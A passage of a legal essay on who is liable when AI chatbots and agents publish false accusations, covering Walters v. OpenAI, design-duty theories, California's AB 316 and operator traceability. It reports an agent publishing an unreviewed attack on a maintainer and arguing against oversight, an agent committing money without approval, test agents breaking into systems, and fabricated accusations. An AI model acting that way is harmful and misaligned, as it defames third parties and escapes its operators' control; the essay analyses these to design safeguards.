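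To show actual malice, Walters cited OpenAI's warnings, arguing that a company that constantly tells people its product makes false statements is plainly aware that it is spreading them. He quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Cason required Walters to show that someone at OpenAI had a way of knowing that this particular output would probably be false, not just that errors happen, and Walters could not.

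**Damages.** Walters testified that he had not been harmed, and Cason held that this rebutted the usual presumption that a false accusation of crime causes harm. Walters could not recover punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires first. He said a request would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth and there was nothing left to withdraw. OpenAI also produced text messages in which Walters celebrated the "massive publicity" the case had brought him.

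Goldman thinks the judgment offers only limited lessons because the claim was so weak, and that Walters should have dropped the claim as soon as he admitted he was unharmed. The judgment also comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. OpenAI had argued in a footnote that ChatGPT's output was never "published" in the legal sense, but none of Cason's three grounds depends on that argument.

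### The case for protecting careful developers

Clay Calvert, a media law scholar, defends the judgment mainly for the incentives it creates in *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He argues that developers now have a reason to warn users clearly and spend money on reducing errors, because both helped OpenAI win. Journalists have a reason to check what a chatbot tells them, because they cannot expect to shift the blame to its developer. If a newspaper reprints a chatbot's false accusation, Calvert expects the person accused to have little chance of winning against the developer and a better chance against the newspaper.

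This is a sensible division of responsibility when there is a person between the model and the public. Riehl had the complaint, the contacts and the professional habits he needed to check the story, and he did not publish it. Giving someone like him the duty to check imposes little burden and prevents most of the harm.

OpenAI's argument about fault also has some merit. The actual malice rule protects people who make honest mistakes about public figures, and nobody at the company had written or seen the sentence about Walters before Riehl saw it. White testified that it was not technically feasible to check each answer for accuracy before the user sees it. Walters replied that OpenAI was claiming the freedom to release a machine that generates lies, on the ground that no person is involved. He pointed out that the rule comes from a case about a newspaper advertisement, at a time when people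 handled everything a newspaper printed. This is a serious objection to applying the rule to language models, but it is not evidence of the knowledge that the rule requires.

In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh himself sets out what he calls perhaps the strongest argument for immunity. A chatbot's answer can be a useful first attempt at research, which the user then checks. The law already protects some tentative accusations for this reason. People who tell the police they suspect a neighbour of beating his children should not have to fear a lawsuit if they are wrong, because the police will investigate.

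Volokh replies that many users stop at the first answer. He imagines a search tool that regularly produces a false quotation saying that a doctor, Jane Schmane, was found guilty of malpractice. Prospective patients have little reason to investigate because they can choose another doctor, but together their decisions could ruin her practice. Volokh expects the problem to get worse as models become more accurate, because people will check them less. The special protections for complaints to the authorities also come with safeguards that chatbots lack, such as penalties for deliberate lies and a hearing at which the accused can respond.

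The danger to lawful speech is harder to dismiss. Volokh acknowledges that judges and juries would have to decide complicated technical questions about which designs were feasible, and that developers who can't predict the result might restrict their models too much. He adds in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that once courts allow some claims, many more will follow, "sound or not". The safest way to avoid falsely calling someone an embezzler is to build a model that never discusses anyone's convictions, but that model would also withhold true information that a prospective business partner has good reason to want.

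That drawback is a reason to require proof of fault and perhaps notice, but it does not justify immunity for every developer that displays a warning. Few scholars who have studied the problem propose such immunity. Henderson and colleagues reject both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage specific technical improvements. The law clinic that filed a brief in *Walters* takes a similar position in the NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You’re a Criminal. Can You Sue?*.

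### Text without a speaker

Dan Burk, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, argues more radically that machine text has no speaker and therefore no defamatory meaning. In his view, a person who writes that Falk forged a certificate is asserting something about her, but when a language model generates the same sentence, nobody is asserting anything, and the accusation exists only in the reader's interpretation. If Burk is right, a court would never need to consider warnings, fault or damages.

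OpenAI came close to this position early in the Walters case. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company suggested that "probabilistic" output can never really count as fact.

But defamation law judges a statement by what it means to its readers. Georgia courts ask whether people could reasonably understand the words as describing actual facts about the claimant. Even a book sold as a novel can meet that test if readers recognise a real person in it, whatever its author intended. Nobody at the telephone company intended the phrase "get it in rear" either, but people who read it in the directory could still laugh at the repair shop. Readers also cannot tell from the text alone that a model's accusation is baseless. Henderson and colleagues point out that false reports of crimes from language models contain the same kinds of detail as true ones, with invented quotations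 attributed to reputable publications.

Even Cason, who ruled for OpenAI, examined what Riehl had seen and what he knew to reach her conclusion. She would have had no reason to do so if machine text could never have a defamatory meaning. Burk's argument is more useful on fault. If there is no speaker inside the model, looking for a guilty mind in it makes little sense, and a court has to examine what the people who built and ran it did.

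### Walters applied to an agent's post

Suppose that Falk's neighbours find the post about the forged certificate through a search engine, and she sues. Most of Cason's reasoning about meaning would not help the defendants. Cason asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the text, and the neighbours are in a very different position. They have not accepted any terms of use, seen a warning, or been told that the model could not open the county's records, and they don't have a copy of the certificate. Quinn Emanuel likewise says that the judgment leaves open what happens when readers do not know that a statement may be fabricated.

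The operator could add a notice to the blog saying that an AI agent writes it. This might lead some readers to doubt the accusation, but on Volokh's reasoning it would be no better than the newspaper's front-page warning. In *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, Tedone (2026) considers it an open question whether courts will still give disclaimers as much weight once people come to trust AI and rely on it in everyday decisions.

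The developer's warnings would still count against the operator, who did see them. The terms that Riehl accepted told users to evaluate the accuracy of output, "including by using human review". An operator who agreed to similar terms and then let an agent post unread accusations could hardly claim not to know that it might invent things. Calvert thinks a journalist who depends on unverified output is acting negligently and recklessly, and it is hard to see why an operator who publishes without reading should be treated better. That carelessness could be enough to prove fault in Falk's case, but a public figure would still face Cason's view that general awareness of errors is not awareness that a particular statement is probably false.

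The ruling on negligence would protect the model developer more than anyone else. Falk could not win simply by showing that the developer knew its model made mistakes. She would need an expert to say what a careful developer would have done differently. But White's evidence about the difficulty of checking output would be much less persuasive here. He said that intervening in real time would undercut a chatbot's main benefit, producing new text within seconds. A blog post about a footbridge, written at two in the morning, could be held until the operator wakes up with almost no harm. That argument works best against the operator and the maker of the agent software, who can install a review gate, because the model developer may not know whether its text will appear in a private chat or on a public blog.

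The ruling on damages depended on Walters's own admissions, so it would not affect a claimant who had lost a contract. Tedone notes that England's serious harm test would have been an obstacle for Walters because the only reader recognised the error. A claimant would not face that obstacle over a post that much of a town had read.

Falk should also ask for a correction before she sues. The footbridge post is still online and the operator can take it down, whereas Walters could say that a request was futile because the conversation was over and its only reader knew the truth. If the operator reads Falk's request and does nothing, she can argue that he is knowingly continuing to publish a falsehood. The Walters judgment offers little guidance on that claim, because nobody told OpenAI about the error until Walters sued.

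## The case for holding developers to design duties

Mark Walters lost on fault partly because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. Several legal scholars think courts should focus on whether the companies behind an AI system built it with reasonable care, as they do in cases about ladders or cars, instead of looking for a person who meant to defame the target or doubted a particular sentence.

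Design duties suit AI agents because often nobody has any state of mind about a post before it appears. But US courts have been reluctant to treat words as products, and product liability law mostly covers injuries and property damage, not harm to reputation.

### Risky agents without intentions

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) present the broadest version of the theory in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They compare an AI program to an agent in the older legal sense, someone who acts for another person and may hurt third parties while doing so. Because the program has no intentions, a rule that depends on intention could leave no one liable. They would instead judge the program's behaviour by an objective standard and hold the people and organisations that design or use it responsible when it falls short.

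Courts cannot read people's thoughts, and the law already holds careless drivers liable whatever they were thinking. Ayres and Balkin would let courts presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and implement the program in cases where a person would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly.

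This would be a large change for public figures. A senator whom an agent had falsely accused would no longer have to prove actual malice against the developer. The actual malice rule is meant to keep people from staying silent for fear of being sued over an honest mistake. Ayres and Balkin justify the change on the ground that a language model has no such fear and no liberty to protect.

Fear of liability could lead a developer to suppress accurate criticism by its agent. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* points out that the US Supreme Court created the actual malice rule because the fear of ruinous damages discourages much more than false statements. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy adds that a model probably cannot tell reliably whether it is writing about a public official or a private person, so precautions meant for private people could soften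 its answers about officials too. Ayres and Balkin reply only that courts do not excuse malicious speakers because listeners want to hear them, which does not address the loss of accurate criticism. The danger is smaller if the duty concerns what an agent may post before a person has read it, since an operator who likes the draft can still publish it.

Ayres and Balkin also reject the comparison between a model and a careless journalist, because a model does not research a topic before writing. That is less true of agents. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh looked up his contributions first, although it did not check its claims about his motives. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a defectively designed product. Its designers would have to choose training data carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly and keep updating the system. Warnings would be necessary but would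 not excuse a careless design. Designers would also be responsible for foreseeable misuse, since they know some people will use a model to defame others.

Users who publish what a model wrote would still have to take reasonable steps to verify it, at least until models make so few errors that relying on them is reasonable. Ayres and Balkin add that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower a person's duty of care.

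### Whether words can be a defective product

Nina Brown had proposed a product liability approach to defamation by chatbots a year earlier, in her article *Bots Behaving Badly*. In the introduction, which The Volokh Conspiracy published, she writes that ChatGPT had already produced defamatory text despite its safeguards. A developer can hardly call such a well-documented kind of error unforeseeable. Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, discussed her article alongside one by Jane Bambauer on negligence and the duty of care.

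The duty requirement is a serious obstacle. Henderson and colleagues reported in 2023 that courts had not applied product liability to pure speech. In one case, the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable for depicting a deadly mushroom as edible. According to Bambauer, courts rule this way partly because publishers owe strangers no general duty to be accurate. Aeronautical charts are an exception, perhaps because pilots use them much like instruments. Families have since brought strict liability and negligence claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, but those cases concern harm to the chatbot's own users.

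Nora Falk, the engineer in the footbridge example, could argue that her complaint is about what the software did. It had the password to a blog, ran on a schedule and published an accusation without anyone's approval. A jury could find that design careless without treating the accusation itself as a product. But the harm still comes from what her neighbours read, so a court might treat her claim as defamation and apply the usual constitutional limits.

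The type of harm is also a problem, because the general duty of care that Ayres and Balkin cite covers conduct that creates a risk of physical harm, and Falk's loss of a contract is financial. Her more realistic option is to sue for defamation and use the careless design to prove fault. Dickinson accepts that approach, but considers a design defective only if a better one was available at the time.

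Henderson and colleagues would go further because they fear that current law may leave nobody liable. The developer does not know about the particular falsehood, and a user who trusts the model may not know either. The law may also favour developers that do not look for errors, since having people correct a model's errors creates evidence that the developer knew about them. They would therefore drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI-generated speech, but without making developers strictly liable. Developers that followed standard practices for reducing false statements would have a safe harbour.

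One of those practices would be to remove persistent errors after a complaint. The paper admits that this fits chatbots badly, because each answer is new, but suggests it could work for text that stays online, such as an agent's post. The proposal's weak point is the word "standard", because letting agents post accusations that no person has read would be standard practice if every company did it.

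### Yao's three kinds of interaction

These proposals give little guidance on how to divide responsibility when an operator gives a vague order and an agent carries it out badly. California's AB 316 stops defendants from using a system's autonomy as a standalone defence, but it does not settle that question either. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) addresses it and proposes a framework for harm caused by agents.

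Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who studied what makes two people act together rather than just side by side. Two people acting together intend to act jointly, make plans that depend on each other's parts, adjust to each other, stay committed, and both know all this. Yao does not believe that AI systems meet these conditions. But agents appear to meet them well enough that people delegate work and stop checking it, and the conditions can help show where the delegation failed.

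In tool use, a person controls each step and decides what to do with the result, as with a text editor. In collaborative planning, the person and the system divide the work, usually with the person setting a goal and the agent choosing the means. Yao's example is a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. The roles can also be reversed, as when lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In autonomous drift, the agent changes its goals or takes new actions without checking with anyone. An example is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm, although its user never asked for that.

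A court would classify the harmful step, not the whole incident, by putting four questions to the interaction log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by doing something irreversible or something that affected a third party?

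A step belongs to collaborative planning if there is a goal and a chain connecting the step to it, even if the operator never authorised the step. It is drift if the chain is missing or the agent pursued a new final aim. The answer to the fourth question shows whether the agent should have stopped for approval, but it does not decide the category.

Yao then matches each kind of interaction to an existing doctrine.

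| Interaction | Doctrine | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Ordinary product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Agent chooses the means to a person's goal | Independent contractor: a client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods | The developer or deployer for dangerous means; the operator for means he controlled or knowingly approved |
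| Person acts on the agent's advice | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation, which is carelessly supplying false information for others' guidance in business | The developer if the interface hid uncertainty; the person if he ignored clear warnings |
| Autonomous drift | Frolic and detour: an employer is not liable once an employee abandons the job for his own purposes | The developer, strictly, for a defective design |

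The comparisons with contractors and employees are less exact than Yao suggests. A contractor who libels someone is liable for it, and so is an employee acting outside the scope of employment, so the victim can still sue the wrongdoer, whereas nobody can sue an AI agent. Yao makes the developer the defendant instead, but neither contractor nor employee doctrine provides for that, so the argument has to come from product liability.

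Under the contractor comparison, operators could also benefit from paying less attention, because their liability increases with their control. An operator who sends five-word messages might face less liability than one who supervises closely. That conflicts with Ayres and Balkin's principle that using an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. Yao partly avoids the problem by counting it against operators if they knowingly grant sweeping autonomy.

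### The "Reputational Attack Agent"

Yao applies the framework to the attack on Shambaugh, calling it the case of the "Reputational Attack Agent", and divides it into three moments.

When the operator delegated the task, they set a lawful goal and the agent chose the means, so this was collaborative planning. The operator wronged nobody by giving those instructions, although the instructions left the agent to publish with very little supervision.

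Yao thinks the agent moved towards drift when it wrote the post, because no specific instruction or reviewed facts supported the personal attack. Applying Yao's own questions gives a less certain answer. A post about a rejected contribution is connected to the operator's instructions to blog and answer comments, and public pressure can help get code accepted. But nobody is known to have given the agent its aim of building a case for the rights of AI contributors.

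If the agent's conduct was drift, the operator's liability for it ends and the developer is strictly liable, but if it was collaborative planning, the operator's control still matters. To tell which it was, a court would have to decide what the agent was trying to achieve, which is close to the search for intentions that the design approach is supposed to replace.

Posting is the clearest of the three. Yao treats it as a means of carrying out the delegated task, but it had legal consequences for a third party, so the agent should have asked first. That conclusion doesn't depend on the agent's aim. Whether it was trying to get its code accepted or to take revenge, the software let it put an accusation on a public website before anyone had read it.

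Yao does not assign final shares of the blame, but says the operator's share depends on how much autonomy he knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs. A "developer or deployer" may bear primary liability if the system allowed autonomous publication without detailed permissions, review gates or checks while it ran. In this case, it is unclear who that is, because OpenClaw's makers, the model companies and the operator each controlled part of the system. The operator also kept switching models, so a claimant would need the records to learn whose model wrote the post.

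### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

From these cases Yao derives a standard of care for developers, the "Reasonable Agent" standard, with four duties:

- **Constraint verification gates.** Before a high-risk action, the agent must describe what it plans to do and obtain approval. These are review gates.
- **Epistemic transparency.** When a person may rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the interface must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
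- **Runtime grounding.** The agent must check periodically that it is still pursuing the operator's goals, especially during long runs or on sensitive subjects. The check could include verifying sources before it makes factual claims.
- **Forensic logging.** Whoever controls the recording must keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool use, permissions and approvals.

The standard's main practical advantage is that a court can establish whether software has a review gate without understanding how a neural network produced a sentence. Falk's expert could also point to safer products already on sale. Yao notes that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex can require approval before certain commands or network requests. Those controls guard against technical damage, and Yao wants similar ones for actions such as publishing factual claims. The existing controls are good evidence that a safer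 design is feasible, but weaker evidence that it would work. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard, and that people may get used to approving every request.

Operators can also switch such protections off. Yao accepts that an informed and specific choice to do so may increase the operator's share of the blame or support a defence that he assumed the risk. But permission to "send replies autonomously" does not cover inventing accusations about a third party, and Yao would still call the design defective unless the system had added narrower permissions, detailed warnings or a fresh check. Falk could also answer the defence by saying that she never agreed to any risk. But if an operator rewrites open-source code to remove a gate that was on by default, the original developer could fairly say that it had done what it could. Henderson and colleagues think it makes more sense to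 hold a third party liable the more he modifies a system.

The party most likely to be liable often controls the logs, which creates a conflict of interest. Yao would treat missing or selective logs as evidence of defective design and let courts draw an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof. This should be effective against a company that runs agents on its own servers. With OpenClaw, though, the transcripts are on the operator's machine, so the inference would mainly count against the operator. It would not have helped Shambaugh, who does not know the operator's name. Yao concedes that strict liability, compulsory insurance or no-fault funds would serve victims better where the liable party cannot pay.

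### Reputational harm in two US proposals

The *AI LEAD Act*, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems and expressly includes "financial or reputational injury". A claimant alleging careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative could have reduced the foreseeable risk. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not escape liability simply because nobody had programmed its agent to attack people.

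An operator who intentionally misused or substantially modified the system would be liable as a developer. A change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Rewriting the persona file would probably not count as a substantial modification of OpenClaw, because its makers encourage it. The operator could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, which would help a claimant if volunteers had written the software.

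Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 also covers reputational injury and would repeal Section 230 after two years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It is unclear whether the administration would support the AI LEAD Act's approach, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The Act's findings say it works "without implicating expressive speech", which is hard to reconcile with compensation for reputational injury, because such injury is nearly always caused by words. Congress also cannot remove the constitutional protection for mistakes about public figures by calling the claim product liability.

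### The EU's revised product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers, and it does not require victims to prove fault. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It appears to be the regime that supporters of design duties want.

The directive does not cover reputational harm on its own. It compensates people for death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, state that pure economic loss and privacy infringements do not by themselves trigger liability. Falk's lost contract is pure economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

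A target who becomes ill may fall within a narrow exception, because personal injury includes medically certified damage to psychological health. But the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. A developer could plausibly argue that the post was information, and the target could plausibly answer that the defect lay in software that published it without approval.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that gives software away as part of its business is not exempt. OpenClaw's makers could rely on the exemption to the extent that they meet its condition, but a company that builds OpenClaw into a commercial product would be responsible for its defects.

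The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a leading centre-right member, said the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The product liability directive does not affect other grounds for compensation, so a European target can still use national defamation law and data protection law.

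## The case for making operators answerable and traceable

Design duties would do little for Nora Falk if volunteers wrote the agent software and the model ran on someone's home computer. But the agent would still have an operator, who chose its goal, gave it the password to the blog and could have switched it off at any time. That is a good reason to make him answer for what it posted.

An operator can take away an agent's passwords, make it ask before posting, or delete it. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh argued against making operators answerable in a post that The Shamblog reproduces. It wrongly claimed that an operator, unlike an employer who can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, can do little except add a note to the agent's instructions. Its own operator eventually deleted both the virtual machine and the server it had used, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted.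 But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

### Shambaugh's proposals

Shambaugh called for policy on identifying AI agents, holding operators liable, tracing who owns an agent, and requiring platforms to enforce these rules. He listed these in a single sentence without working out the details, but he had good reason to want all four. Liability would be little help to Falk if she could not find the operator. A label saying that software wrote the post would warn her neighbours, but it would not tell her whom to sue. The matplotlib agent identified itself as an agent, but its operator has still not given a name.

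Shambaugh argues that people normally correct each other through public disapproval, as Ars Technica's readers did over the invented quotations. He described the agent as "ephemeral, editable", and endlessly copyable, so disapproval has no lasting target unless somebody can connect the agent to a person.

Shambaugh also explained that safeguards at the large AI companies are not enough because they do not cover open models running on people's own computers, which he said were already widespread. In those cases the operator may be the only person who can prevent an attack. He thought it mattered less than many people assumed whether the agent's operator had ordered the post. If so, harassment had become easy and untraceable, and if not, the software had attacked a person who stood in its way.

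### Negligence and vicarious liability

The most direct legal route is to show that the operator was careless. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) summarises the state's general rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill in the management of their property or person". Carelessness might include giving the agent reckless instructions or more access than its task needed, failing to look at its posts for weeks, or ignoring a complaint.

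Employment law has a similar claim, negligent supervision, against an employer who knew or should have known that a worker was likely to cause a certain kind of harm and did nothing about it. In February 2026, an operator could plausibly have said he had never heard of a coding agent attacking a maintainer. That excuse is weaker now, especially for someone whose own agent has already drawn complaints. As with careless design, though, Falk would probably have to use poor supervision as evidence of fault within a defamation claim.

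Vicarious liability would spare her that work. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. The reasons are that the employer profits from their work and can usually pay damages. The same reasoning seems to apply to a person who sends out an agent to work for him.

The employment analogy fails because vicarious liability holds one party liable for a wrong that another has committed. An agent that is not a legal person owes Falk no duty and cannot commit a legal wrong against her, so there is nothing for the operator to be vicariously liable for. Courts also ask whether an employee was trying to serve the employer, which is hard to determine for software. This is also a problem for Yao's account of drift.

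Agency law already has a different answer. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the standard American summary of that law: "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this approach, the operator posted the accusation himself, with the agent as his tool. He could not argue that the agent was acting for its own purposes, as an employer can argue about an employee. Falk would still have to prove that the operator was at fault, though, because the court could judge only the operator's conduct.

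A few defendants may still try to argue that the software is a separate wrongdoer. Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot, which had promised a passenger a discount he was not entitled to, was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the decision does not bind US courts and arose from a simple consumer dispute. The chatbot also ran on the airline's website under the airline's name, so it was easier to trace to its operator than a pseudonymous blog would be.

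### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has banned this kind of argument by statute. The governor approved *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Shambaugh. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

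The ban was a precaution, since the California Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant that had won with such a defence. It cited Air Canada as one that had tried. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), which sponsored the bill, told the governor that the bill only clarified what even its opponents agreed should be the law.

AB 316 creates no new claim, so Falk would still have to prove every element of defamation, including fault. The statute expressly allows any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was partly to blame. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to make this clear, after business groups feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved.

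An operator therefore cannot argue in his defense that the agent acted alone. He can still argue that no reasonable person would have expected an agent writing about building projects to invent a forgery, or that a stranger had slipped instructions into an email the agent read. He will probably support these arguments with the same logs he would have used to blame the agent, and judges will have to decide when he is in effect doing so. If Falk counts as a public figure, the operator can also argue that he never doubted the sentence because he had not seen it. That argument denies part of her claim, so AB 316 probably does not bar it.

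The statute also doesn't establish how to divide the blame among several defendants. Srinivasan (2026) points out that it assumes a simple chain in which one company builds a system, another deploys it and a user directs it. Developers can now combine agents from different providers. If Falk's operator ran an agent that delegated its research to a second company's agent, and the second agent produced the false claim, AB 316 would stop all the defendants from blaming the software but would not determine who should pay.

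### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on AI agents and hacking law

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026, a US federal appeals court also refused to treat an agent as the one who acts. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop the Assistant from using Amazon's site, but the appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, lifted that order.

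The court read "whoever" to mean a person and called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It then had to decide whether Perplexity or the user had accessed Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, but only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), this was why the court found that the user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which doubts about a criminal statute favour the defendant, because Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

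The ruling still stands, but it is preliminary. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the Assistant. The lawsuit continues in the district court.

The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and did not address whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, which includes defamation. Their reasoning still gives some guidance on publishing. Their conclusion that an agent is a tool fits defamation law easily, since a defamation claim also needs a person as defendant. The technical test would also point to the operator of an OpenClaw agent, because the operator's machine, not the model company's, connects to the website where the post appears.

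Taking the test much further would be a mistake. In the court's view, only one party had accessed Amazon, but several people can be liable for publishing the same libel, as a reporter and a newspaper often are. Showing that the operator published the post about Falk would therefore not clear the developer. The rule of lenity also does not apply in an ordinary libel suit. And the location of a computer is a poor guide to blame, because Falk's injury would be the same wherever the software ran. Wu notes that agents are increasingly moving onto their providers' servers, and ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court left room for a different answer where a developer has more control over its agent.

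Another difference is that Perplexity's users asked for the purchases, whereas an operator may never have asked for an attack. In *Ninth Circuit*, Masnick (2026) discusses incidents in which agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other companies' systems. The prevailing view was that nobody had violated the hacking law, partly because it requires intentional access and no person had decided to break in. The law firm Shumaker expects similar difficulty with other statutes that depend on what a person "knows" or "intends".

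The gap is smaller when the defamed person is a private individual, because carelessness is enough for liability. Masnick also mentions Robert Morris, who was convicted under the same hacking law after his 1988 computer worm did far more damage than he had intended. An operator who starts an agent and leaves it alone for days is more like Morris than like someone shopping for toilet paper.

### Finding the operator

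None of this helps Falk until she knows whom to sue. In the United States she can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order the host to disclose its records on the account, often an email address and the internet addresses used to log in. Those may lead to a home internet provider, or to a company that rents out servers and has the operator's billing details, so she may need a second order against that company. The company that supplies the model may also have payment records, unless the model runs on the operator's own machine.

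US courts do not grant these orders automatically, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required claimants to try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for each element of their claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's interest in staying anonymous. Many other states use versions of this test. Delaware's highest court held in 2005 that a public figure does not have to prove actual malice at this stage, because showing what an unknown person was thinking is nearly impossible.

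Falk would have a good chance of unmasking the operator, because the county's records could prove the post false and a lost contract could prove harm. Shambaugh might have had a harder time, since he named no damages when an interviewer asked. The company in *Dendrite* failed to unmask one critic because it could not show that his messages had hurt it.

The duty to notify the speaker may also fail to alert the operator. If Falk sends the notice to the blog's contact address, the agent may be the only reader, and it may even reply. An operator who never checks the account could lose his anonymity without knowing he had a chance to object.

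Knowing the operator's name does not guarantee evidence either. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Amazon Injunction* warns that records of what an agent did can be split between the user's device, the user's account and an outside AI company. The matplotlib operator may have destroyed the only complete interaction log by deleting the agent's machine. Courts can punish people who destroy evidence once they should expect a lawsuit, but that does little to deter someone who expects to remain unknown. A target should therefore ask the host and any known model company to preserve their records as soon as possible, well before filing a claim.

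### The host's position

The host can usually remove the post in minutes, but under Section 230 it rarely has to. The statute covers only content from another person or entity, so Falk could argue that it does not apply to text no person wrote. This argument would probably fail, because the operator or the model developer is at least partly responsible for creating the post, and neither is the host.

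However, a host that supplied the agent would face the same arguments as any other model developer. This would apply to a blogging service whose own AI writer composed the accusation.

Section 230 also protects a "user" of an online service, and in 2006 California's highest court protected a woman who had reposted another person's finished article. An operator who gave the agent its subject, persona and schedule should not be able to rely on that case by saying that he merely passed on text from the model company, because he helped to create the post.

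Even a judgment against the operator may not remove the accusation. In 2018 the same court refused to make Yelp take down reviews that a lower court had found defamatory after the reviewer never appeared to defend herself. If the operator ignores a court order, Falk has to rely on the host, which has no legal duty to take down the post, though many hosts will do so once they see a judgment.

Shambaugh's proposal that platforms should enforce identity rules might hold up better under Section 230 than a duty to remove posts would. A host can check who runs an automated account without judging what it posts, so requiring this check need not treat the host as a publisher. Congress could avoid the Section 230 question by writing the requirement into federal law.

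Some hosts already have such rules. GitHub's terms allow accounts that exist only to run automated tasks, but a person must set up each one, give a valid email address and accept responsibility for what it does. The person owes that responsibility to GitHub under a contract, which does not give someone like Shambaugh a claim, and a valid email address need not reveal anyone's name. Wikipedia requires bots to get approval before editing, but TomWikiAssist still wrote articles until volunteers noticed.

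The dispute over Comet shows how hard these rules are to enforce against someone who disagrees with them. In a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) said it required all AI agents to act transparently on its site. It accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as an ordinary Google Chrome browser and of getting around a block within 24 hours by releasing a new version. Masnick replies that browsers and privacy tools leave out identifying labels every day. That is true, so a host cannot safely treat a missing label as a sign of bad faith. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, so a host has a contract to enforce if it can find the other party.

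### Work on agent identity

Researchers and standards bodies are trying to make agents easier to trace to their operators. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that training an agent to behave well is not enough, and that outside systems should also be able to attribute its actions to a person or other legal entity. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain that this is difficult because AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent is often a group of instances running on several models. The agent called MJ Rathbun ran on models from several companies, so a record of which model wrote a sentence would not by itself identify the person behind the agent.

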